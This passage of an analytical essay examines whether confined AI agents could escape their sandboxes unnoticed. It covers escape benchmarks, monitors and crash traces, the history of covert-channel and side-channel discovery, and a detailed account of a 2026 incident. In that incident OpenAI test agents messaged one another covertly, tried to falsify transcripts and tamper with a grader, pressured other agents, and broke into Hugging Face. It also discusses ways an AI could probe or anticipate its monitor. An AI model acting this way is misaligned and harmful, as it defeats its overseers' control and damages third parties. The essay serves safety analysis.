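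SandboxEscapeBench is mostly a test of recall. Every task has a documented weakness and a known solution, and the newest flaw with a known date is from 2024, so all the models could have been trained on descriptions of these flaws. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, notes that every successful breakout used an already disclosed flaw. The low message counts therefore don't measure how many trials an agent would need to discover a new one.

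An agent that remembers published attacks must still notice which of the many weaknesses it has read about is present, and then adapt an attack to the particular machine. The results at level 4 suggest that this can be harder than remembering the attack. Mythos Preview escaped in 30% of runs at level 4 and 87% at level 5, and the other three new models never escaped at level 4. Both level 4 tasks depend on a program running outside the container, which the agent has to learn about by exploring. Two of the three level 5 tasks depend on well-documented flaws in particular versions of Linux, which an agent can recognise from the version number. This explanation is tentative because there are only two tasks at level 4.

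AISI has since run a test that comes closer to testing discovery. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra broke in on 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol did not break in on any run.

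The successful models found routes that the network's builders had not put there. Such a route may still combine known flaws in a way nobody had considered. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Analysts who respond within 20 minutes, as the water utility's did, would have had plenty of time to stop it.

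### Four ways out that nobody planted

During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, agents escaped in four ways that the researchers had not intended. Two relied on unchanged default login details. In the other two, the agent used a different operating system flaw from the one the task was meant to test.

The designers had not foreseen any of the four channels. They knew a great deal about sandbox security and were setting up a test of escape, yet they overlooked default passwords. All four channels depended on information that was already public. An agent can therefore find an unforeseen channel without discovering anything new, by recalling something that the people containing it have forgotten or not thought to check. The benchmark's limitation to known flaws is thus less reassuring than it may seem.

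In one of the four cases, the agent remembered that a default login key existed and where it was published online, so it could download the key and log in without guessing. In another, Opus 4.5 identified the operating system version, checked that a flaw other than the intended one was likely to be present, and exploited that flaw, although a ready-made program for the intended attack was in a folder it could read.

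The researchers discovered these routes by examining transcripts of successful escapes, and then closed them. Closing them afterwards was safe because the virtual machine still confined the agents. Without this second barrier, the first clear evidence of a route might have been an agent already outside. The internet download would have been a useful trace for anyone watching. Blocking internet access would have prevented the download, but not an attempt to guess a default password.

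### What the crashes gave away

In the longer runs with newer models, agents trying to exploit a weakness sometimes crashed their own sandbox, which left a very conspicuous trace and prevented them from running any more commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs.

| Model | Failed runs in which the agent crashed its sandbox | Typical point of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 14 | 16% of the way through |
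| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 of 31 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 19 of 30 | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 32 | 5% |

These medians may make the crashes look slightly earlier than they were. Agents often carried on for many turns after a crash, guessing at the answer or trying to tell the researchers that the sandbox was broken. These extra turns lengthen the transcript, so the crash falls proportionally nearer the start.

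Marchand and colleagues counted crashed runs as failures partly because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's activity. On that assumption, all of Mythos Preview's failures in these tests would have been noticed. This supports the weak version of the reply, that a failed attempt gives warning. It gives little support to the strong version, that escape is infeasible, because 76 of the 90 runs (84%) succeeded, and keepers whose only alarm was a crash would have missed them.

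On the harder tasks, the chance of escape would depend heavily on how operators responded to a crash. On one level 4 task, Mythos Preview escaped in one run and crashed the sandbox in the other four. If operators shut it down for good after the first crash, its chance of escape would be about 20%. If they assumed an ordinary fault and restarted it each time, it would probably escape within a few attempts. With one try per task, it would solve about 15 of the benchmark's 18 tasks, compared with all 18 with five tries. Computers crash for many innocent reasons, and only about a quarter of the crashes that the researchers classified took down the whole virtual machine. The rest affected only the container or the software around it, which an operator might restart without much thought.

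The researchers did not ask the agents to avoid detection. An agent trying to stay hidden might skip attacks that risk a crash. That would remove this warning, but it would also leave the agent with fewer ways out. The search for crashes covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show what traces the successful runs left.

A successful escape can go unnoticed. CoSAI (2026), the second-year review of an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a case from Anthropic's testing. A simulated user asked Mythos Preview to escape from its container and send a message. It did so with a multi-step attack it had developed itself. No alarm went off, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while in a park. The agent also published details of its attack on several public websites without being asked.

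### Adding a defender

Researchers have tested agents much less often against someone trying to stop them. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers compare defences with the abilities of attackers but almost never with one another on a shared benchmark.

Anthropic's Siren test includes a partial defender. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside. The test used 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the project. Nobody told or permitted the models to leave. Recent models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable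 authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Mythos 5.

When the instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Such instructions are a useful precaution for a system that tends to follow them, but they do not help to catch one that ignores them.

The defence is a program called auto mode, which checks each action before it runs. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that it blocked 96% to 100% of the cases of unauthorised use in offline replays. If a checker did as well against every probe and each block ended the task, an AI would get about one probe before the task ended.

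However, a replay applies the checker to actions that an agent has already taken, so the agent cannot respond to a block by trying another way. These agents were also trying to finish a task, not to get past a checker. Cruder defences do badly against an attacker that adapts. In a study Rashidi describes, a language model looked for ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and tested its attempts in a sandbox. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. Auto mode should be harder to evade than a list because it checks whether an action fits what the user wants, but only a test against a live, adaptive opponent could show how much harder.

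Developers have begun to use live monitors on their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspected escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. In tests that used its standard sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary, but they did find that models had made use of mistakes in the settings. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of its own. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming them.

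Recording test runs was not enough on its own to catch incidents quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which agents had acted against real systems, the earliest in April.

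## How security researchers found channels that designers had missed

The agents that escaped from AISI's test sandboxes relied almost entirely on already published flaws. The people who first discovered such flaws had no description to work from, so their methods are better evidence about whether past discoveries needed many trials (premise 1). Some ran millions of trials, while others read a design, worked out what was probably wrong with it, and then ran far fewer tests.

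### Random inputs by the million

Fuzzing is one of the most successful ways of finding flaws by trial and error. A program called a fuzzer generates a vast number of varied inputs, feeds them to the software and checks for crashes or memory errors. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Miller and colleagues proposed the technique in 1990. Fuzzing does not require any understanding of the software. A common type of modern fuzzer saves any input that reaches code no earlier input had reached, then alters the saved inputs to make new ones. It therefore gets graded feedback, as Thompson's algorithm did.

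Böhme and Falk report in *Fuzzing* (2020) that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone. To learn what adding machines gains, they fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and recalculated the results as if the fuzzers had produced inputs faster.

Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find known flaws again. The researchers calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine finds in about six hours. Finding new flaws was harder, because each additional flaw in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines by some factor, perhaps two. If the factor is two, finding ten more flaws takes about 1,000 times as many machines.

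Böhme and Falk explain this by comparing inputs to balls drawn from an urn, with a colour for each flaw. Common colours turn up early. A colour still missing after a million draws is probably rarer than one ball in a million, so the next million draws may not produce it either. In their hypothetical example, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five more critical bugs in a month. An attacker with 250 million machines could then expect to find at most another five in the same time.

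A confined system that fuzzed its sandbox would usually be searching software that other people had already fuzzed, so each new flaw would take a lot of computing to find. It would also be very conspicuous, because a fuzzer makes progress by crashing things. Fuzzing therefore supports premise 1. It also supports premise 3, that trials leave traces, whenever the system has to fuzz the real target. But the law applies to a whole collection of flaws and doesn't predict how hard any particular one is to find. In the same experiments, the fuzzer found one known flaw within 20 seconds in every run on a single machine, and never found two others.

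The law may also not always hold. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated fuzzers can speed up by a larger factor than the increase in machines, and suggests that this challenges the law. However, better coordination speeds up the search without making the remaining flaws any more common.

A searcher can also reduce the effort needed by choosing where to look. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for allocating fuzzing sessions among projects. The most efficient strategy needed about 92 sessions per vulnerability. The least efficient needed about 680, although it also had the highest rate of triggering flaws. Even 92 sessions involve a great many trials, because each session tests a large number of inputs.

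### Leaks that Lampson thought of

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The paper reports no trials, but lists the leaks he could think of. Some are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read.

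Others use features that nobody intended for communication. The program can encode data in its bill, because the owner gets a copy. It can open and close a file while another program checks whether the file is in use. It can also vary how hard it works the computer, causing changes in speed that a second program will detect. Lampson credits the last two ideas to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

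If two programs share a processor, one can slow the other down, so no experiment is needed to show that this channel exists. How much it can carry is harder to work out. Lampson expected the channel to be slow, but pointed out that a suitable code would carry a message reliably as long as the effect on the computer was not zero.

He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This was the argument from unforeseen channels, more than 40 years before Yudkowsky's version. But he thought the number of channels was finite, and he proposed rules to block whole classes of them. Under one rule, the customer decides in advance what outsiders can observe, including the bill and the load on the machine. The operating system then enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless work.

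Every leak on Lampson's list needs somebody outside who is watching for the signal. A contractor could tap out company secrets on a radiator pipe, but only an accomplice in the next room would understand them. A confined AI with no accomplice would be signalling to nobody and would get no feedback. If it had one, the people monitoring it might not notice the leak. Lampson observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

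### Timing a secret key

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker could work out a secret encryption key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. People already knew that timing could leak information, but they intuitively expected it to leak very little. Kocher started from the design of a common procedure for using a key, which does an extra multiplication for some of the key's digits and skips it for others, so the total time depends on the key.

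An attacker can guess the key one small part at a time, testing every part against the same set of timings. After a wrong guess, the later predictions stop matching the measurements, so the attacker can go back and correct it. Kocher realised that the system gave graded feedback, like the worn combination lock, although its designers thought it gave only pass or fail.

He also calculated that, with 250 timings, the attack would tell a right guess from a wrong one about 84% of the time. He then timed 5,000 operations on an ordinary PC, divided them into groups of 250, and measured a success rate of about 88%. Some of his other ideas remained theoretical, including attacks on a faster way of using RSA keys and on a US government standard for digital signatures.

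Kocher still took many measurements, timing a million separate multiplications to see how much they varied. But he did this on his own computer, and the measurements checked and refined an idea he had reached by reasoning, whereas Thompson's 205,000 trials also had to produce the idea.

An attacker may not have to send anything to a real target. Kocher noted that it might be enough to eavesdrop on messages and record how long each reply takes. The target's normal work then provides all the trials, so its keepers see no failed probes. This is a counterexample to premise 3 for any attacker who can listen in.

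Designers could add random delays, but attackers can average them out by taking more timings. In Kocher's example, raising the variation from a hundredth of a second to one second increases the number of timings needed from 1,000 to 10 million. He preferred to scramble each input before the computer applies the key, so that attackers don't know which calculation they timed. Even then, the average time can reveal how many of the key's binary digits are ones, and Kocher warned that the method was not proven to prevent timing attacks.

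### Several discoveries of the same flaw

Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, are the best-documented case of people finding a hidden channel by reasoning. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data stays in its cache, a small store of fast memory. A program can use this to read memory it has no permission to access. Meltdown affects most chips Intel had made since 1995.

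*How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018) describes how Jann Horn of Google found the flaws. In late April 2017, Horn was reading Intel's manuals, which run to thousands of pages, to check that the hardware could handle some demanding code. He noticed that data from the processor's wrong guesses stayed in the chip and realised that it might leak. A colleague, Felix Wilhelm, pointed him to related research, which gave him the idea of forcing the processor to make guesses it would not normally make.

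Horn tested some of his ideas on a computer borrowed from another colleague. He told the chipmakers on 1 June, about five weeks after he had started reading. Horn (2018) reported attacks that worked against real software on a few Intel and AMD processor models, although variants of the problem affected many more. His general theory was correct, but he still had work to do for particular chips. Nobody has published how many trials he ran.

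A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria found Meltdown by another route. The team had already built a defence against a weaker attack, and noticed that technology companies were working surprisingly hard to add that defence to Linux. According to the Taipei Times (2018), the researchers concluded that the companies must be secretly fixing something much worse.

Even then, they thought the attack was possible only in theory. *How a researcher hacked his own computer and found worst chip flaw* (Busvine, 2018) describes the weekend in December 2017 when Daniel Gruss, one of the team, ran a test program at home and saw it print private web addresses from his own browser. He and two colleagues spent hours ruling out a mistake.

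*Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' website, credits three teams with finding Meltdown independently and two people with finding Spectre. Kocher was among the discoverers. But some of them had been reading each other's work. A July 2017 blog post by the researcher Anders Fogh partly inspired some of the others, though not Horn, who had already reported his findings.

Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, argues that Meltdown was ripe for discovery. Researchers had studied leaks through the cache since about 2005. By the end of 2016, published work had shown that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden read before refusing it, and that its guesses about what to run next leak information. Fogh describes Meltdown at that point as "a single blind spot on the map", surrounded by known results.

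If several people find the same flaw within a year, after it has existed for more than 20 years, earlier papers probably made the discovery possible, not one person's genius. An AI that has read the current papers is in a similar position to find the next such flaw. So are the people monitoring it, although in this case the chipmakers had access to the same papers and didn't find the flaw first. Hackaday (2018) mentions a paper from the early 1990s that warned about this kind of cache leak.

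However, even the people who knew most about the subject could not tell whether the flaw was real by reasoning from public knowledge. Fogh suggested his idea to the Graz researchers in March 2017, but all of them, including Fogh, were "super skeptical", and they put it aside. In July he tested it and got a false negative, which he blames on having simplified the experiment too much.

This moderately supports premise 2, that a confined system would need trials too. Reasoning narrowed an enormous search to a handful of ideas, but the researchers still had to try them on real chips, because the manuals did not describe the chips' exact behaviour. We also hear mainly about ideas that worked. Other researchers may have reasoned just as carefully towards flaws that turned out not to exist.

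The case is much more damaging to premise 3. The discoverers warn on their website that an attack leaves no traces in traditional log files. Keepers who relied on those logs would have missed both Fogh's failed experiment and Gruss's successful one, even on a machine they were monitoring.

### A hundred million times more guesses

Fogh, Horn, Gruss and Kocher all experimented on computers that they owned or had permission to use. The operators of systems that might later have been attacked could not see or stop those trials. Security researchers usually work this way, so the number of trials behind a discovery is often no guide to how many the eventual target would see.

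We have estimates of how much difference this makes for password guessing. A well-run website stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, instead of the password itself. A hash is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker at the login page has to send every guess to the live site, but one who has stolen the file of hashes can hash guesses on their own hardware and look for a match.

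*An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, by Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, estimates how many guesses a password must withstand to be safe when attackers guess through the live site, and when they have stolen the password file. The first figure is about a million. The second is at least 100 trillion, or 100 million times as many, and assumes that attackers use 1,000 graphics processors for four months on a million accounts. The researchers describe both estimates as coarse and repeat them in *Pushing on String*.

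A site can also allow far fewer password guesses. Florêncio and colleagues point out that someone who has forgotten a password is unlikely to try more than about a dozen, so there is little reason to allow hundreds of thousands. The blog Ride the Lightning quotes a US government guideline that limits attackers to 100 consecutive failures per account in any 30 days. Such a rule limits how much an attacker can experiment, even if nobody reads the log.

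The table shows the chance of guessing a random password of eight lower-case letters, of which there are about 209 billion.

| Where the attacker tries the guesses | Guesses per account | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Live site with the 100-failure limit | 100 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Live site without a strict limit | 1 million | 1 in 209,000 |
| Private hardware, with the stolen file | 100 trillion | Certain |

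Passwords that people choose themselves are easier to guess than random letters. In one study that Florêncio and colleagues cite, 48% of passwords at Carnegie Mellon University were found within 100 trillion guesses, although the university required at least eight characters, including four different kinds. An attacker who has found a password in private can log in on the first attempt, and the site records an ordinary login.

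But the attacker must first get the file. Florêncio and colleagues found that attacks of this kind were possible in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time. Stealing the file involves probing the live system, which can leave traces. Keepers who cannot see the guessing may still be able to prevent it by guarding whatever the attacker would need to copy.

### AI systems that read source code

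Outside researchers can install a copy of a sandbox's software and practise attacking it unobserved. A confined AI would have to do this inside the sandbox, where its keepers can record every command. Reading the source code and thinking about it is harder to monitor, and AI systems have become good at finding flaws this way.

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model a few thousand lines of Linux code containing a flaw he had already found. His article *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* reports that the model identified the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported nonexistent flaws in 28. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but it also reported a similar flaw that nobody had known about. In both tests the model read the code without running it.

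A system that acted on every such report would be right 8 times in 36. If we treat each report as an independent attempt, a monitor that caught 1% of failures would stop the system before its first success about 3% of the time, and one that caught half would do so about 64% of the time. These figures overstate the AI's chances, because finding a flaw is easier than using it.

Later systems test whether a suspected flaw is real. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. They found 54 planted flaws and 18 that the organisers had not planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

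Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes agents that read a program's code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

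Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without exposing it. Böhme and Falk's exponential law therefore does not apply to a system that can read code. The law depends on how rarely random inputs trigger a flaw, and a flaw they almost never trigger may still be easy to see in the code.

Those agents ran many trials on copies that Anthropic had given them for that purpose. A confined system whose job is to test software might have the same opportunity, and its operators would have trouble telling whether it was doing its job or practicing an escape. If it could read software but not run it, it would have to choose among its unconfirmed ideas and try them on the real sandbox.

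### What a system can learn in advance

An AI can study more of its sandbox beforehand if the sandbox is built from publicly available parts. Standard software is the easiest to study, since anyone can download it and often read its source code. Its default settings are public too, which is why agents could escape AISI's sandboxes using default passwords. Outsiders can also buy the same model of processor, and a real chip has physical effects that a simulation would leave out. Horn's results suggest that the exact model matters.

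Local settings are harder to know in advance. An administrator may have changed a default, added a shared folder or forgotten to remove an old account, and no public document will mention it. A confined system can often discover these details quietly by looking at what it already has permission to see.

The monitor may also be partly public. Anyone can download the Sigma collection of detection rules and check in private which actions would trigger them. If the operators use a publicly available language model as their monitor, an outsider can test different wordings on a copy. An AI could also do some of this by imagining how the monitor would respond, especially if the monitor is another copy of itself. If the monitor's rules are private, the AI has to learn about them by probing the live monitor, and each probe risks an alarm.

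Keepers therefore have reason to test the barrier publicly, because the benefit of removing its flaws usually outweighs the help that testing gives an attacker. A monitor gains more from secrecy, which is why Babcock and colleagues advised hiding the details of alarms. But secrecy is only a partial defence. Kocher's attack assumed that the attacker knew the target's design, but Kocher thought that in practice the attacker could probably infer it from the timings.

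Staff habits are the hardest part to copy. CISA's attackers could learn them from the analysts' email, but a confined AI could do so only if somebody had given it access. Otherwise it cannot privately test in advance how quickly a particular engineer will respond on a Sunday night. It can make a harmless mistake and time the response, but the engineer will see the mistake.

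## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Most of the security researchers in the last section experimented on their own machines, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 experimented on live systems. Some of these systems belonged to OpenAI, which had built the agents, and others to companies that had no part in the test. The incident therefore tests premises 2, 3 and 4 of the reply together and adds a recent case to the history behind premise 1.

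The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents got software packages through Artifactory, a server on OpenAI's network that fetches packages from outside and stores copies.

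Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. An agent with several days to spend on an impossible task had little left to try except other ways to get a passing score.

### The message board and the break-in

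The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised it could create folders in Artifactory's storage and other agents could read their names. It asked for ideas in a folder name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another this way. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran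 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents reached the internet through previously unreported flaws in Artifactory. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. Early the next morning, an agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data, and that afternoon an agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers.

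### Thousands of failures

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the actions failed and led nowhere, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

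This is good evidence for premise 2, that a confined system would need many trials. The agents knew a great deal about computer security and still failed thousands of times. Suppose 9,000 of the actions were failed probes and detecting any one of them would have ended the attack. The agents would then have had an even chance of getting through only if each failure had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being detected. A monitor that caught one failure in 100 would almost certainly have stopped them. This estimate is rough, because not every action was a probe and many took place on a machine belonging to another company's customer, where neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was watching.

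Some of the important steps took much less searching, and much of the testing came before the attempt that mattered, as with the metal ball and the cup. OpenAI's log shows that an agent uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face at 04:35 on 11 July and that the server returned private data at 04:38. The agent had been working on the file since at least 03:12. Later that day, an agent confirmed that a more powerful method would work without using it, and an agent ran a command that way only afterwards. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the attackers sent a destructive request to its cloud service, they asked for the action to be simulated, not carried out.

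The agents had also practised before July. OpenAI trained the persistent model during a period when agents could already use Artifactory to exchange messages and reach the internet. In one training task, an agent could not set the time of a social media post as instructed, so it took control of the machine, changed the time that way and earned a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run. The count of 17,600 actions excludes these earlier trials, so it understates how much experimentation led to the attack.

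### Experiments for the benefit of others

Agents on the board could run what METR calls self-risking experiments, in which an agent risked failing its own task so that others could learn something. An agent working alone would have had no reason to run them.

Early on 9 July, for example, an agent reported that its container had crashed and restarted, and asked whether anyone could make this happen on purpose. Another agent urged a third, which had little of its computing budget left, to try a method that might permanently end its run. The third agent announced the test and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, the others worked out that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

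Another project concerned ExploitGym's automatic grader. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could never observe its own grading. One agent suggested leaving behind a small script that would send a message to the board when something read the flag file. The agent that left the script would no longer be running to read the message, and a malfunction could spoil its grade. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway.

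At first, agents kept setting off their own scripts and had to apologise to the board for false alarms. A few scripts then reported that the grader had run, but little else. On 11 July, after several other agents had helped improve its script, one agent's message showed the beginning of the command that started the grader.

An agent with a large budget coordinated much of this work. It appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little time left. The recruiters could be insistent, and one told a hesitant volunteer that it had no chance of passing anyway and that the experiment "saves hundreds".

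If one of these experiments crashed an agent, the others on the board learned from the failure and could continue the search, which would have ended if a single system had been working alone. METR judges that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the group's results by itself.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent in a group therefore does not undo the group's progress if later agents can read the files it left.

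Pooling sometimes led to bad conclusions. After two large waves of container restarts, one agent inferred that more would follow at the same interval and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came when it had predicted. Pooling also made the search more conspicuous, since hundreds of agents working together produced far more traffic than one.

### An imaginary check

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested that the group could calculate the flags from public information. Another agent later retrieved its real flag and found that it matched the calculated one. From then on, any agent on the board could have produced the right answer without attacking anything.

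The agents did not think this would be enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would read transcripts of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. But as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up this check, and an agent could have passed just by submitting its calculated flag.

The agents acted on this belief for days. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, because they expected the grader to find the first place the flag appeared in the transcript. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones. Others tried to falsify their transcripts or interfere with the grading. METR believes these efforts made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

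The attack came from the same work. METR had an AI system examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the system classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

The agents' inference was reasonable because the paper was the best evidence they had. But they could not have worked out whether OpenAI had switched on a particular check by thinking more about the paper, because that was a local detail, like the forgotten laptop in Bob's office. They could, however, have been less confident in their answer.

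An agent could have tested the belief by submitting its calculated flag, but this would have used up its only submission, and it would have stopped running before it learned the result. The agents understood this problem, and they left scripts behind partly to find out whether a submission had passed. METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have passed with a calculated flag without the others knowing.

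The agents dealt better with a mistake they could check. Their main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers were running the programs that ExploitGym had told the agents to attack. It sent agents to look for a connection. They found none, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack.

Earlier sections treated withholding feedback as a way to slow a search. In this incident, it stopped the agents from discovering an easy way to cheat, but they looked for the missing information elsewhere, including on another company's servers. A keeper who withholds feedback therefore also has to guard the places where a system might look for it.

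### Traces in the open

Premise 3, that trials leave traces, held up well. The agents had written their messages into storage on OpenAI's server. When OpenAI copied that part of the storage on 20 July, it contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. From a sample of the rest, METR estimated that over 90% came from attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks and that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. Innocent activity was therefore rare in this storage, which reversed the usual base-rate problem.

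The traces were much harder to interpret than to find. METR's researchers spent about $400,000 on computing for AI analysts, and sometimes took a while to catch the analysts' mistakes. At Hugging Face, the attackers had encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding.

Even a detailed record of actions can mislead people about why the agents acted. Hugging Face inferred from its reconstruction of the agents' actions that they had come to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were mainly trying to understand the grader. The aims overlapped, since 89 of the 100 agents in METR's sample also showed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts.

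### Warnings and responses

Detection requires people to notice a trace, understand it and act in time, and each of these failed at least once.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | OpenAI staff see agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | None reported | Acting |
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning of the internal network | Staff investigate but let the run continue | Acting |
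| 4–5 July | Artifactory stops working and an alert follows | Staff rebuild it, and testing resumes on 7 July | Understanding |
| 8–18 July | Agents build a new board and attack Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the activity | Noticing |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security tools produce signals | Staff cut off access on 13 July | Noticing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | Understanding |
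| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity around Artifactory | OpenAI stops the tests | Acting in time |

The first message board began in May, when an agent in training left a note asking others to upload a file it lacked. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, an OpenAI team observed both the messages and the forbidden access, but OpenAI describes no response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Willison reports that in June the company started training the persistent model with access to Artifactory, where it could read earlier agents' messages.

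The 27 June alert is the clearest case of a warning that people noticed and largely understood. OpenAI's responders linked the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. They had missed that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and the agents kept it for another week.

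On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. An alert the next day led responders to the unauthorised administrator access. This time they quickly took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the server's developer. But the leaders of incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI therefore repaired the server without dealing with the behaviour that had led agents to attack it.

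Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got through to the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The rebuilt server had kept them offline for less than two days. OpenAI's log of key events contains no alert for the next 11 days, during which agents attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI system for sorting security alerts and connecting related ones detected the attack. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several tools had produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of private data and the attackers' last recorded action. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone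 within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face was also lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's AI analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some external process ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. One of those agents mistook the error message for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

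Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. When its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with Anthropic's models, safety filters blocked much of the work, so they ran a Chinese model on their own computers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

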